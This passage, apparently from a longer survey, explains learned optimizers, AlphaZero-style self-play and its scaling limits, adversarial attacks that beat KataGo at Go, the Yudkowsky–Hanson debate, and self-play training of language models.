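More recent work has extended the range of learned optimizers with far less compute than VeLO. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) used 4.5 GPU-hours for outer training, while VeLO used more than half a million times as many chip-hours. They trained the optimizer on only four image-classification tasks, with images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels and runs of at most 2,000 steps. Celo2 then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks in its outer training, and remained stable. On a 50,000-step image task, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the time.

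Much of this wider range came from leaving fewer decisions to the learned part of the optimizer. An earlier version, Celo (2025), took 24 GPU-hours to train and also learned how to vary the step size during a run. It failed on large tasks, and Moudgil and colleagues blame the learned step sizes. In Celo2, people choose the learning rate by trying seven values, and a fixed formula rescales every update.

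Celo2 also adjusts the updates to a whole layer at once, a technique borrowed from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer. In one comparison, Moudgil and colleagues made the two methods identical except that Celo2 used its learned rule where Muon uses a running average of gradients. The learned rule did about as well as the running average on a language model with 124 million parameters, with final losses of 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon.

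*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) focuses on long runs. Outer training usually starts every inner run from random weights, so too much of it goes to the early steps, which the optimizer soon handles well. The paper's method, ELO, saves the point at which a run reached its lowest loss and often restarts from there. This gives the optimizer more training on the later steps, where it tends to fail, but makes outer training less stable. ELO therefore has the optimizer imitate a hand-designed one at first and gradually withdraws that guidance.

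ELO needed less than seven hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. When applied to Celo2, it produced an optimizer that reached lower losses than Muon and AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, it improved on the original Celo2, but Muon was still the best. Huang and colleagues used AdamW for outer training, so the optimizer that ELO produces does not train its successor. As in architecture search, people found the ways to reduce compute. Metz and colleagues had predicted a similar reduction in 2022.

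### A learning rule for games

An optimizer needs a loss to minimize. In reinforcement learning, a learning program called an agent acts in an environment such as a game and receives rewards, and a separate rule turns its experience into a loss. Human-designed rules rely on concepts such as *value*, the total reward an agent can expect from a situation. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues regarded it as an open question whether a machine could discover alternatives to such concepts.

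A group at Google DeepMind, again led by Junhyuk Oh, published a machine-discovered learning rule called DiscoRL in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025). A neural network, the *meta-network*, defines the loss from the agent's predictions and rewards. The agent also makes extra predictions that have no meaning at the start. The meta-network begins with random weights, and a large population of agents uses it to learn, each in its own environment. The outer process then adjusts the meta-network in whatever direction would have made the agents perform better. Some of the extra predictions came to indicate that a large reward was near, or how varied the agent's choices were about to become.

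Oh and colleagues produced the first version, Disco57, by training on 57 Atari games. They then tested it, without further adjustment, on two sets of environments that had not been used in its training, ProcGen (a group of games with computer-generated levels) and DMLab-30 (a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds). They added both sets to the training to produce a second version, Disco103. They tested both versions on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, none of which had been used to train either version.

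Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several benchmarks. It worked well in unseen environments where the agents received very different information and had different available actions. It also worked for agents much larger than those used to train it. Training on more environments, and more varied ones, produced a stronger rule.

This is wider transfer than NASNet's, whose designs moved from one set of photographs to another. But only a way of learning transferred, so each new agent still has to learn its own game from the beginning. Training the rule on Atari does not produce an agent that can already play NetHack. The rule also does not help to discover its successor, because it only trains agents, while a process that people designed adjusts the meta-network.

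### One capacity with many uses

These systems improved only at changing a network's weights in response to feedback. This skill has many uses because image recognition, language modelling and game playing all depend on it. Celo2 could train a language model after training only on tiny pictures, so the skill transferred across tasks. This was not a gain in general capability, because Celo2 had learned nothing about language and the language model learned about it from its training text.

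Chalmers's fallback reply, that G need only raise the ability to create systems with H, is more relevant here. A much better optimizer could help create systems with many abilities. But AdamW and Muon already train such systems, so the learned optimizer matters only to the extent that it trains them better or with less compute. Muon was still ahead of the learned optimizer on the largest model in the 2026 comparisons.

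Transfer also affects whether a learned optimizer can keep improving itself, because the optimizer must generalize to the unusually difficult task of training an optimizer. VeLO could train many kinds of network but not a copy of itself, which limited its self-improvement.

Even a loop that worked would reach a limit if G were the number of steps saved. A run of 10,000 steps can't be cut to less than one step, so an optimizer that doubled its speed in every generation would have almost nothing left to save after 13 doublings. Further gains would have to come from things an optimizer doesn't choose, such as better data or a better architecture.

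## How does self-play raise playing strength, and where does it level off?

A self-play program produces its own training data, which improves as the program gets stronger, whereas a learned optimizer has to work with whatever data people give it.

Self-play is older than Eurisko. Starting in the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM developed a checkers program that adjusted the weights in its scoring formula partly by playing against a copy of itself. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro, also of IBM, developed TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon from its own games and came close to the level of the best human players. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues cite both as forerunners of programs that learn from first principles.

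Chess took longer. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier report on the same work, describes several attempts. The program Meep started from random weights, learned by self-play and won 13 of 15 games against international masters, the rank below grandmaster. Giraffe reached a similar standard. But people had designed the features both programs used to judge a position, and both relied on a search method that chess programmers had refined over decades.

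### The AlphaGo Zero loop

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, removed most of that human knowledge in stages. Its program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned to imitate expert players and then improved by self-play. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explained the method in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017).

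A single neural network takes a board position and outputs a list p of probabilities, one for each possible move, and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

The program doesn't simply play the move with the highest p. It first runs a tree search, which in AlphaGo Zero's training consisted of 1,600 simulations per move. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the tree doesn't yet contain. The network evaluates the new position, and the search adds that evaluation to the averages for the moves that led there. At every step along the line, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of:

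Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached after the move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of earlier simulations that took it. A move with a high P has a large U at first, so the search examines it early. As N grows, U shrinks and Q matters more.

The program then turns the visit counts into a new list of probabilities, π. In the simplest case, a move's share of π is its share of the simulations. The program picks a move according to π, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Each position in the game becomes a training example, together with its π and z. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise:

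loss = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when v was a bad forecast of the result. For a given π, the second term is smallest when p equals π. The third term, in which c is a small constant, penalises large weights so that the network doesn't just memorise its examples. The updated network then plays the next games.

### One position, worked through

Suppose a position has three plausible moves, and the program runs 800 simulations, as AlphaZero did in training. The figures below are invented.

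| Move | Network's probability p | Simulations | Search probability π |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 400 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 240 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 160 | 0.2 |

The early simulations mostly follow B, because the network gave it the highest probability. But the positions after A have better evaluations, so A's Q rises and the search runs more and more simulations there. A's share goes from 0.2 to 0.5.

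Those search probabilities are the training target. With natural logarithms, the second term of the loss is 1.25 for the network's current p, and it would fall to 1.03 if p matched π. Training therefore raises A's probability towards 0.5 and lowers the others. If v was 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, so training also raises v. One game's result is weak evidence about a position, but the errors tend to average out over millions of games.

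Suppose that after training, the network gives move A a probability of 0.5 before any search. The next search starts from that figure, so the same 800 simulations can look further past A. They might raise A's share to 0.8, or find a strong reply for the opponent and lower it. Either way, the result becomes the network's next training target. Each round therefore stores some of the last search's findings in the network, so the next search can use its simulations to find something else.

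### The Elo scale

Almost all the results for self-play use Elo ratings, which predict the outcome of a game from the difference between two ratings. If player i has rating rᵢ and player j has rating rⱼ, player i's expected score is:

Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 Elo points raises the stronger player's expected score to about 64%, 200 points to 76%, and 400 points to 91%.

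Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, explain that a player's Elo rating is based on a strength, γ. Player i's expected score against player j is γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ). The rating is 400 × log₁₀ γ, so adding 400 points multiplies strength by ten and adding 100 points multiplies it by about 1.8. Expected scores depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change them.

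### Results in Go, chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero's first run took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and at the end of the run it won a match against that version by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The program reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, a version that also used human games and features. The Elo formula predicts a score of 87% from that lead, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master.

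AlphaZero applied almost the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It dropped a few features that suited only Go, such as using rotated and reflected boards as extra examples. A separate network learned each game, starting from random weights, with the same settings apart from the learning rate and the amount of random exploration. For each game, 5,000 of Google's TPU chips ran the self-play games and 16 newer ones trained the network.

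| Game | Training time | Opponent | Match result | Implied Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws | About 50 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | Won 91.2% of games | About 400 |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% of games | About 80 |

The figures in the last column come from applying the Elo formula to the match results. The chess figure is small partly because of draws; AlphaZero won 155 of the 161 games that had a winner. Silver and colleagues also note that draws compress the Elo scale in high-level chess. In Go, the opponent was a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for the same number of steps as AlphaZero, not the version trained for 40 days.

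In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and beat Stockfish even when AlphaZero had only a tenth of the thinking time. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. It was general in that one method worked for three games.

### Does playing strength amplify itself?

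Here G is playing strength. A stronger version of AlphaZero plays better games, and its search returns better move probabilities. Both help make the next version stronger.

After each round of training, AlphaGo Zero tested the new network against the best one so far and replaced the old one only if the new one won 55% of the games. A 55% score corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points, or 22% more strength on the γ scale. A chain of such replacements looks like Chalmers's induction with δ equal to 1.22. But the test only rejects smaller steps and can't guarantee that more steps of that size will follow. When progress slows, the program has to train for longer between replacements. AlphaZero dropped the test and kept updating one network.

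The procedure that amplifies the program's skill also never changes. However well it plays Go, the program can't alter the size of its network, the number of simulations, the formula for Q + U or the learning rule. People chose all of these, and their choices made a large difference. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games. Replacing an older type of network with a residual network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. Together, these changes increased γ roughly a thousandfold.

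To see how much the feedback contributes, we would want to compare self-play with training on a fixed source of games. The AlphaGo Zero experiments include a comparison close to this, with a network of the same design that learned from human expert games. That network was stronger at first and better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-play version was beating it within 24 hours. The human games didn't improve during training, but they also lacked search probabilities to learn from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of improving games.

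### What more computing buys

Two studies trained hundreds of small AlphaZero players to measure how playing strength grows with the amount of computing used. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, the largest on which an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly. Neumann and Gros used mainly Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game on a board with rotating sections, and added the seed-sowing game Oware. They repeated each Connect Four and Pentago training run six times.

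In both studies, the best available rating rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Playing strength γ therefore follows a power law, γ ∝ C^α, where C is training compute and the exponent α differs between games.

| Game | α | Elo from ten times the compute | Expected score with twice the opponent's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | About 1.25 | 500 | 70% |
| Connect Four, Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
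| Oware | 0.37 | 150 | 56% |

Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex has a higher α. They suggest the type of game or the design of the networks as the cause, since Jones varied the number of layers and they didn't.

With an α of 0.55, each doubling of compute multiplies strength by about 1.46. Ten doublings multiply it by about 45, a gain of some 660 Elo points. If each doubling counts as a generation, every generation multiplies strength by the same factor, as strict tracking requires. But each generation uses twice as much compute as the one before, so on fixed hardware it also takes twice as long. The tenth doubling uses as much compute as everything before it. Strength therefore grows as a power of time, which is far slower than the exponential growth that generations of equal length would produce.

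The line connects the best results from many networks, and the best network size increases with compute. A single network's playing strength follows an S-shaped curve and flattens, so someone has to start again with a larger network to stay on the line.

Jones looked for sudden jumps that might indicate a network had found a key insight, but strength rose smoothly. He rounds the Hex result to a rule that a player with twice the compute wins two games in three, and notes that a simple model gives the same figure. In the model, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent has a 2/3 chance of holding the highest. Jones thinks the match may be a coincidence, but the model is useful because it produces the rule even though nothing in it improves itself and each draw is as likely to win as any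 other.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) gave Elo-style ratings to agents that learn single-player tasks, treating their results as matches against one another. These ratings also rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, although no opponent was improving alongside the agents. We therefore can't infer from the shape of the curve how much of a self-play program's progress came from the better games it played against itself.

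### Where the curves flatten

In a small game, the limit is perfect play. Jones's best Hex players matched the program MoHex, and on the 9 × 9 board his method could reach that level in under three hours on one graphics processor. In Connect Four, the largest networks came within ten Elo points of a program that never makes a mistake, an expected score of more than 48% against it. Neumann and Gros found that strength followed the power law until it got close to this limit. Chalmers would count the limit as a structural obstacle, because no better player is possible.

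Larger games leave more room for improvement. Each step up in Hex board size adds about 500 Elo points between random and perfect play. It also multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven and the compute needed to see any improvement over random play by four. Nobody has solved chess or Go, so nobody can say how far AlphaZero was from perfect play. Many experts believe that perfect chess ends in a draw. If so, the best programs should draw more of their games as they improve, and rating differences will become harder to measure.

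*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests that chess engines may keep improving over many orders of magnitude of compute, but points out that beyond a certain strength they can already beat any human. Much of that improvement would therefore be of no use to someone who only wants to win against people.

Neumann and Gros note that AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero improved very little late in training, perhaps because their networks were too small rather than because of the games themselves. They calculate from their power law that the networks were up to 100 times too small for the compute DeepMind used to train them. They caution that the law comes from simpler games and a simpler type of network and may not apply to Go or chess. A small network was also a reasonable choice for matches, since it evaluates more positions in the time allowed.

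Under the training rule, a plateau of this kind can arise when the search returns the probabilities that the network already gave. Then π equals p, and the second term no longer improves the network. A larger search might still find improvements, so this plateau depends on the number of simulations. A different plateau occurs when the search finds better moves but the network can't represent them all.

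AlphaGo Zero seems closer to the second case. After 40 days, its network had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) puts top human professionals at about 3,600 to 3,800, so by these figures the network alone was weaker than top professionals. The search was still choosing much better moves than the network, which suggests that the network had more to learn. However, part of the gap arose because the rated program searched for five seconds per move, compared with about 0.4 seconds in training.

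*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a system trained with less computing that shows a similar gap between play with and without search. Starting from random weights, it trained for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. Its network of 6.3 million weights reached 3,251 points on the study's own scale with 100,000 searches per move, and 1,658 without search. A larger network later matched the smaller one's strength but did not exceed it in the time available. More search can also make up for less training. In Hex, Jones found that ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much compute during play.

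Larger networks can even play worse. In Oware, the largest ones ended up weaker than some smaller ones, although a large network can represent anything a small one can. Neumann and Gros suspect the cause was the board encoding, which used whole numbers instead of yes-or-no values. They saw the same failure in a simple test problem, and it disappeared when they restored AlphaGo Zero's rule that a new network must beat the old one before it can generate games.

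### When each version beats the last and nothing improves

Self-play also relies on the assumption that a version which beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones, according to *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019). This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. If the first version always plays rock, the second learns paper, the third learns scissors and the fourth returns to rock, so each version beats the one before it but the fourth is the same as the first.

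Elo ratings hide such cycles because they place all players on a single scale. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A equally often, all three get the same rating, so the ratings can't predict who will win. A test against the previous best version, like AlphaGo Zero's, wouldn't detect the cycle either.

Whether self-play is guaranteed to converge depends on the game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss and both players see everything. Games with hidden information, such as poker, lack this guarantee, and the players' strategies can cycle. The proof describes an ideal process, though, and a network of limited size can still cycle on the way to equilibrium.

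Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, compare the structure of many games to a spinning top. Height represents playing strength, and width represents the number of cycles among players of that strength. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards the tip, where only a few styles of play remain. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found this shape in human games from two online chess sites. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where cycles were most common among players who won between 40% and 60% of their games.

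A self-play program may therefore have to get through a wide middle region before it reaches the top. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that training against a varied population of players helps, because a new player then has to beat many styles at once. AlphaGo Zero succeeded without such a population. Silver and colleagues report that it progressed smoothly, without the oscillation or forgetting that earlier work had led them to expect. But their ratings came from games between a limited range of programs. Researchers later trained opponents specifically to beat a very strong Go program, and those opponents won with unusual strategies.

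### What the method needs

AlphaZero needs exact rules, which its search uses to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it. Its designers also used the rules to choose the network's inputs and outputs, including details such as whether a player may still castle. They set the maximum length of a game and adjusted the amount of exploration to the typical number of legal moves. Silver and colleagues say that the program had no other knowledge of the games. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned to predict the effects of moves instead of using the rules in its search.

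Self-play also needs a fast simulator. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second, and used more than 99% of its chips to play games rather than to train the network. If each game had taken an hour in the physical world, playing them one after another would have taken about 5,000 years. Eurisko, by comparison, ran about 10,000 simulated fleet battles.

Finally, there has to be a clear winner. The result z follows from the rules, and nothing the network learns can change how the program scores a finished game, whereas Eurisko's heuristics could raise their own scores. With two opposed sides, the result also remains informative as the player improves, because its opponent improves at the same rate. A program would learn very little from a fixed opponent once it won every game.

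## Does skill gained by self-play carry over to other tasks?

The AlphaZero network that beat Stockfish at chess could not have played Go. It took an 8 × 8 board as input and chose among 4,672 coded moves, while the Go network took a 19 × 19 board and chose among 362. Each game had its own network, so nothing one network learned was available to the others. *Learning to Play* suggests that the networks' shared structure may contain some element of general learning, but notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

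The training method did carry over to other tasks. Each time, people had to adapt it.

### What people changed to reuse the method

AlphaZero's search relies on a game's exact rules, which a video game doesn't supply in a form a search can use. DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a substitute for those rules. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any reward. A third estimates the best moves and the likely result. The search runs entirely on hidden states, which need not resemble the board as long as they lead to good predictions.

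MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record on 57 Atari games. DeepMind's researchers had to make it account for points scored during a game, since AlphaZero used only the final result. Most of these Atari games have no opponent, so MuZero learned them by playing alone rather than against itself. The researchers still had to train a separate network for each game.

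*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices by playing a single-player game. The usual method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Finding such a shortcut is equivalent to splitting a three-dimensional table of numbers, called a tensor, into simple pieces, one for each multiplication. Each move in the game subtracts one piece, and the player tries to reduce the table to zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications, two fewer than Strassen's method, though only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1.

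The game often had more than a trillion possible moves, so the researchers changed the search to sample a few of them. They also designed a new network and gave it solved examples made by adding random pieces together. Neural networks rely heavily on matrix multiplication, so a faster method could in principle speed up the training of a better AlphaTensor. The 47-step method can't do this because it doesn't work in ordinary arithmetic, which neural networks use.

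*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof as inspired by AlphaZero. AlphaProof looks for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Random moves almost never complete a proof, so the researchers began with a network trained on code and mathematical text, then trained it on proofs that people wrote in Lean. They used a language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements for practice. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, after people translated them into Lean by hand.

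MuZero needed no human games, but AlphaProof needed a large body of human mathematics before its search could find anything. David Silver, Thomas Hubert and Julian Schrittwieser helped to create AlphaZero and later co-wrote the AlphaTensor and AlphaProof papers. Chalmers's fallback reply was that a narrow system might build other systems with the abilities it lacks, but AlphaZero built none of its successors.

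### How a weak player beat KataGo

AlphaZero's skill at one game did not carry over to others. Researchers used KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, to test whether skill gained by self-play at least covers the whole of a single game. KataGo learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search could also query the frozen network to predict KataGo's replies.

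The first adversary used 0.13% as much training compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers wrote a rule that prevented KataGo from passing at such moments, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

They repeated the training against the repaired version, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training. The new adversary led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. When KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary still won 97.3% of games. At ten million simulations per move, which would take more than an hour on a good home computer, it won 72% of 50 games.

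KataGo's network usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones. The adversary won these games even though it plays badly and loses to human amateurs.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent.

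In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, also beat KataGo, winning a three-game match 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* puts the handicap at about 18 points and quotes Shin as saying that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Shin won the deciding game by concentrating on territory and avoiding fights.

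KataGo can therefore be too strong for the world's best player on equal terms and still lose to someone who knows one trick.

### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to repair the weakness by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired network, and it began to win again with a slightly different version of the attack.

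Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two fixes of their own. In the first, KataGo and the adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the second, they trained a new Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

| Program attacked | Repair | Attacker's win rate | Simulations per move |
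|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Some self-play games start from ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More than twice as much of this training | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine-round arms race | Repeated training against new attackers | 42% | 65,536 |
| New Go program | Different type of network | 78% | 65,536 |

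The attackers had different amounts of training, so their win rates measure the repairs only roughly. The rise from 47% to 65%, for example, doesn't mean that extra training made KataGo weaker. The repairs did make attacks harder. FAR.AI, the research group behind the second study, reports in *Beyond the Board* that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move.

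In the arms race, KataGo learned to beat each attacker it trained against, usually more than 95% of the time. But a new attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of KataGo's compute, beat the final version in 81% of games at 512 simulations per move and 4% at 4,096. All the attackers in the arms race used some form of ring, and although people found the variations about equally easy to defend against, each was partly a new problem for KataGo.

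Another attacker exploited a different weakness to win 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 simulations per move. It set up a position where KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

The failure of the new network design suggests that the cause lies elsewhere. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program has little reason to explore unusual positions against an opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way. If neither side builds a large ring, neither learns how to attack or defend one. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper network would solve the problem.

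### What KataGo's losses mean for its Elo rating

KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. Elo ratings do not show this kind of cycle. Wang and colleagues found it near the highest level of play, where Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top model predicts few such cycles.

The adversary could practise against an opponent that never changed and query that opponent's network at will. Few human players would do well against an adversary with those advantages, so the test was arguably unfair. But Pelrine needed only the game records to use the attack. The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either program. People who used the attack by hand beat several other programs.

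A high Elo rating therefore shows that a self-play program wins in the kinds of position its opponents usually reach, not that it has learned principles that hold in every position. A beginner can learn to defend a ring of stones from a short explanation, but KataGo still hadn't fully learned to do this after years of extra training on examples.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Before anyone found these weaknesses, AlphaGo Zero had restarted the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson about how fast AI might improve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published his essay *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* in 2017. "Foom" is his word for a very rapid rise in ability.

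He argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side. Hanson had expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on many specialised parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero needed neither, and in three days it surpassed what people had learned over centuries of study. One laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else with a simpler design than before.

Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. But he argued that if progress were slow and specific to each subject even for systems as general as people, a less general system should not have improved so quickly. He also noted that Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any self-improvement of the kind he had emphasised in 2008.

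Hanson replied that software had long included simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks. Computers sort lists and fit lines to data far better than anyone can, and the same sorting program works on any list. He saw AlphaGo Zero as an impressive new tool of this kind. But most real problems require complicated combinations of tools, so he considered one more tool weak evidence about whether a small group could outpace the whole economy. He thought the complexity of the human brain and of the broadest AI systems would be better evidence.

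Yudkowsky and Hanson were partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky's evidence was about how fast a simple method could master a subject, while Hanson's objection was about how many subjects one method could cover. AlphaZero also supported Yudkowsky a little on breadth, since almost the same method worked for chess and shogi. The later adaptations gave Hanson some support, because each needed new parts and AlphaProof needed a great deal of human knowledge.

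In a later comment on the version that Yudkowsky posted on LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models. They too had a simple design, used a lot of computing power and beat more specialised programs, which fits Yudkowsky's view of architecture. But they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that Hanson had emphasised.

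### Training on many games at once

Four years after AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind tried to train one agent that could play many games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that a computer can rearrange to produce a vast number of games. A game might require an agent to stand near a purple ball or keep an object away from another player. The agent sees the world from its own position and receives a description of its goal.

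Several populations of agents trained one after another, and each new population began by imitating the best agent from the previous one. Throughout training, the system chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agents. DeepMind reported that by the end, an agent had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds.

The researchers then tested the agents on games kept out of training. The final agents scored at least some points on almost every generated test game, and the few exceptions were impossible even for people. They also coped with some games designed by hand, such as hide and seek. After another 30 minutes of training on a difficult new game, they could often play it much better.

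The XLand agents transferred their skill much more widely than AlphaZero, because the same network could play a new game without training from scratch. But scoring some points in a new game is a low standard, and all the games shared the same physics, controls and way of describing goals. The agents learned to explore, move objects and respond to other players in XLand, and these skills don't help with chess or mathematics. The tasks were varied because people had designed a world in which a computer could generate many related ones.

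### Self-play in language models

A language model starts with much more breadth than an XLand agent, because it has already learned from text on almost every subject. To train it by self-play, researchers need a supply of tasks and a way to check the answers.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) has one model both set and solve puzzles. The model writes short computer programs and turns them into three types of puzzle: predicting a program's output, working out an input that would produce a given output, and writing a program that fits a set of examples. A computer runs each proposed program to find the correct answer, and rejects programs that don't work, are unsafe or don't give the same result every time.

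The model earns a reward for solving puzzles and another for proposing useful ones. If it solves a proposed puzzle in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for proposing it is:

1 − s if s is greater than 0, and 0 if s is 0

A puzzle that the model solves one time in four earns a reward of 0.75, while one that it always or never solves earns nothing. This reward keeps the tasks difficult but possible, as an equally matched opponent does for AlphaZero.

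The model trained only on these programming puzzles, but its largest gains were in mathematics. A seven-billion-parameter coding version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 raised its average score by 15.2 points on mathematics tests and by 5 points on coding tests. Larger models gained more overall, from 5.7 points at three billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

*SPIRAL* (2025) is closer to AlphaZero. Two copies of a model play simple text-based games, such as tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a version of poker with three cards. The rules determine the winner, and the opponent gets better as the model does. After training on Kuhn poker alone, a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters scored 8.6% higher on mathematics tests and 8.4% higher on tests of general reasoning. It also did better than a model trained to imitate 25,000 expert games. The researchers think that habits such as working through cases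 and calculating expected values carried over from poker to mathematics.

In *R-Zero* (2025), one copy of a model writes mathematics questions and another answers each one many times. The system treats the most common answer as correct, without using a program or rulebook to check it. The copy that writes the questions gets the highest reward when about half the answers agree.

Later systems used outside material. In *SPICE* (2025), one copy of the model writes questions from a document, and the other copy answers them without seeing the document. In *Self-play SWE-RL* (2025), a model inserts bugs into real software and then learns to repair them, and the software's tests check the repairs.

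| System | What the model trains on | What checks the answers | Reported gain on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | Programs it writes itself | Running the program | 15.2 points in mathematics |
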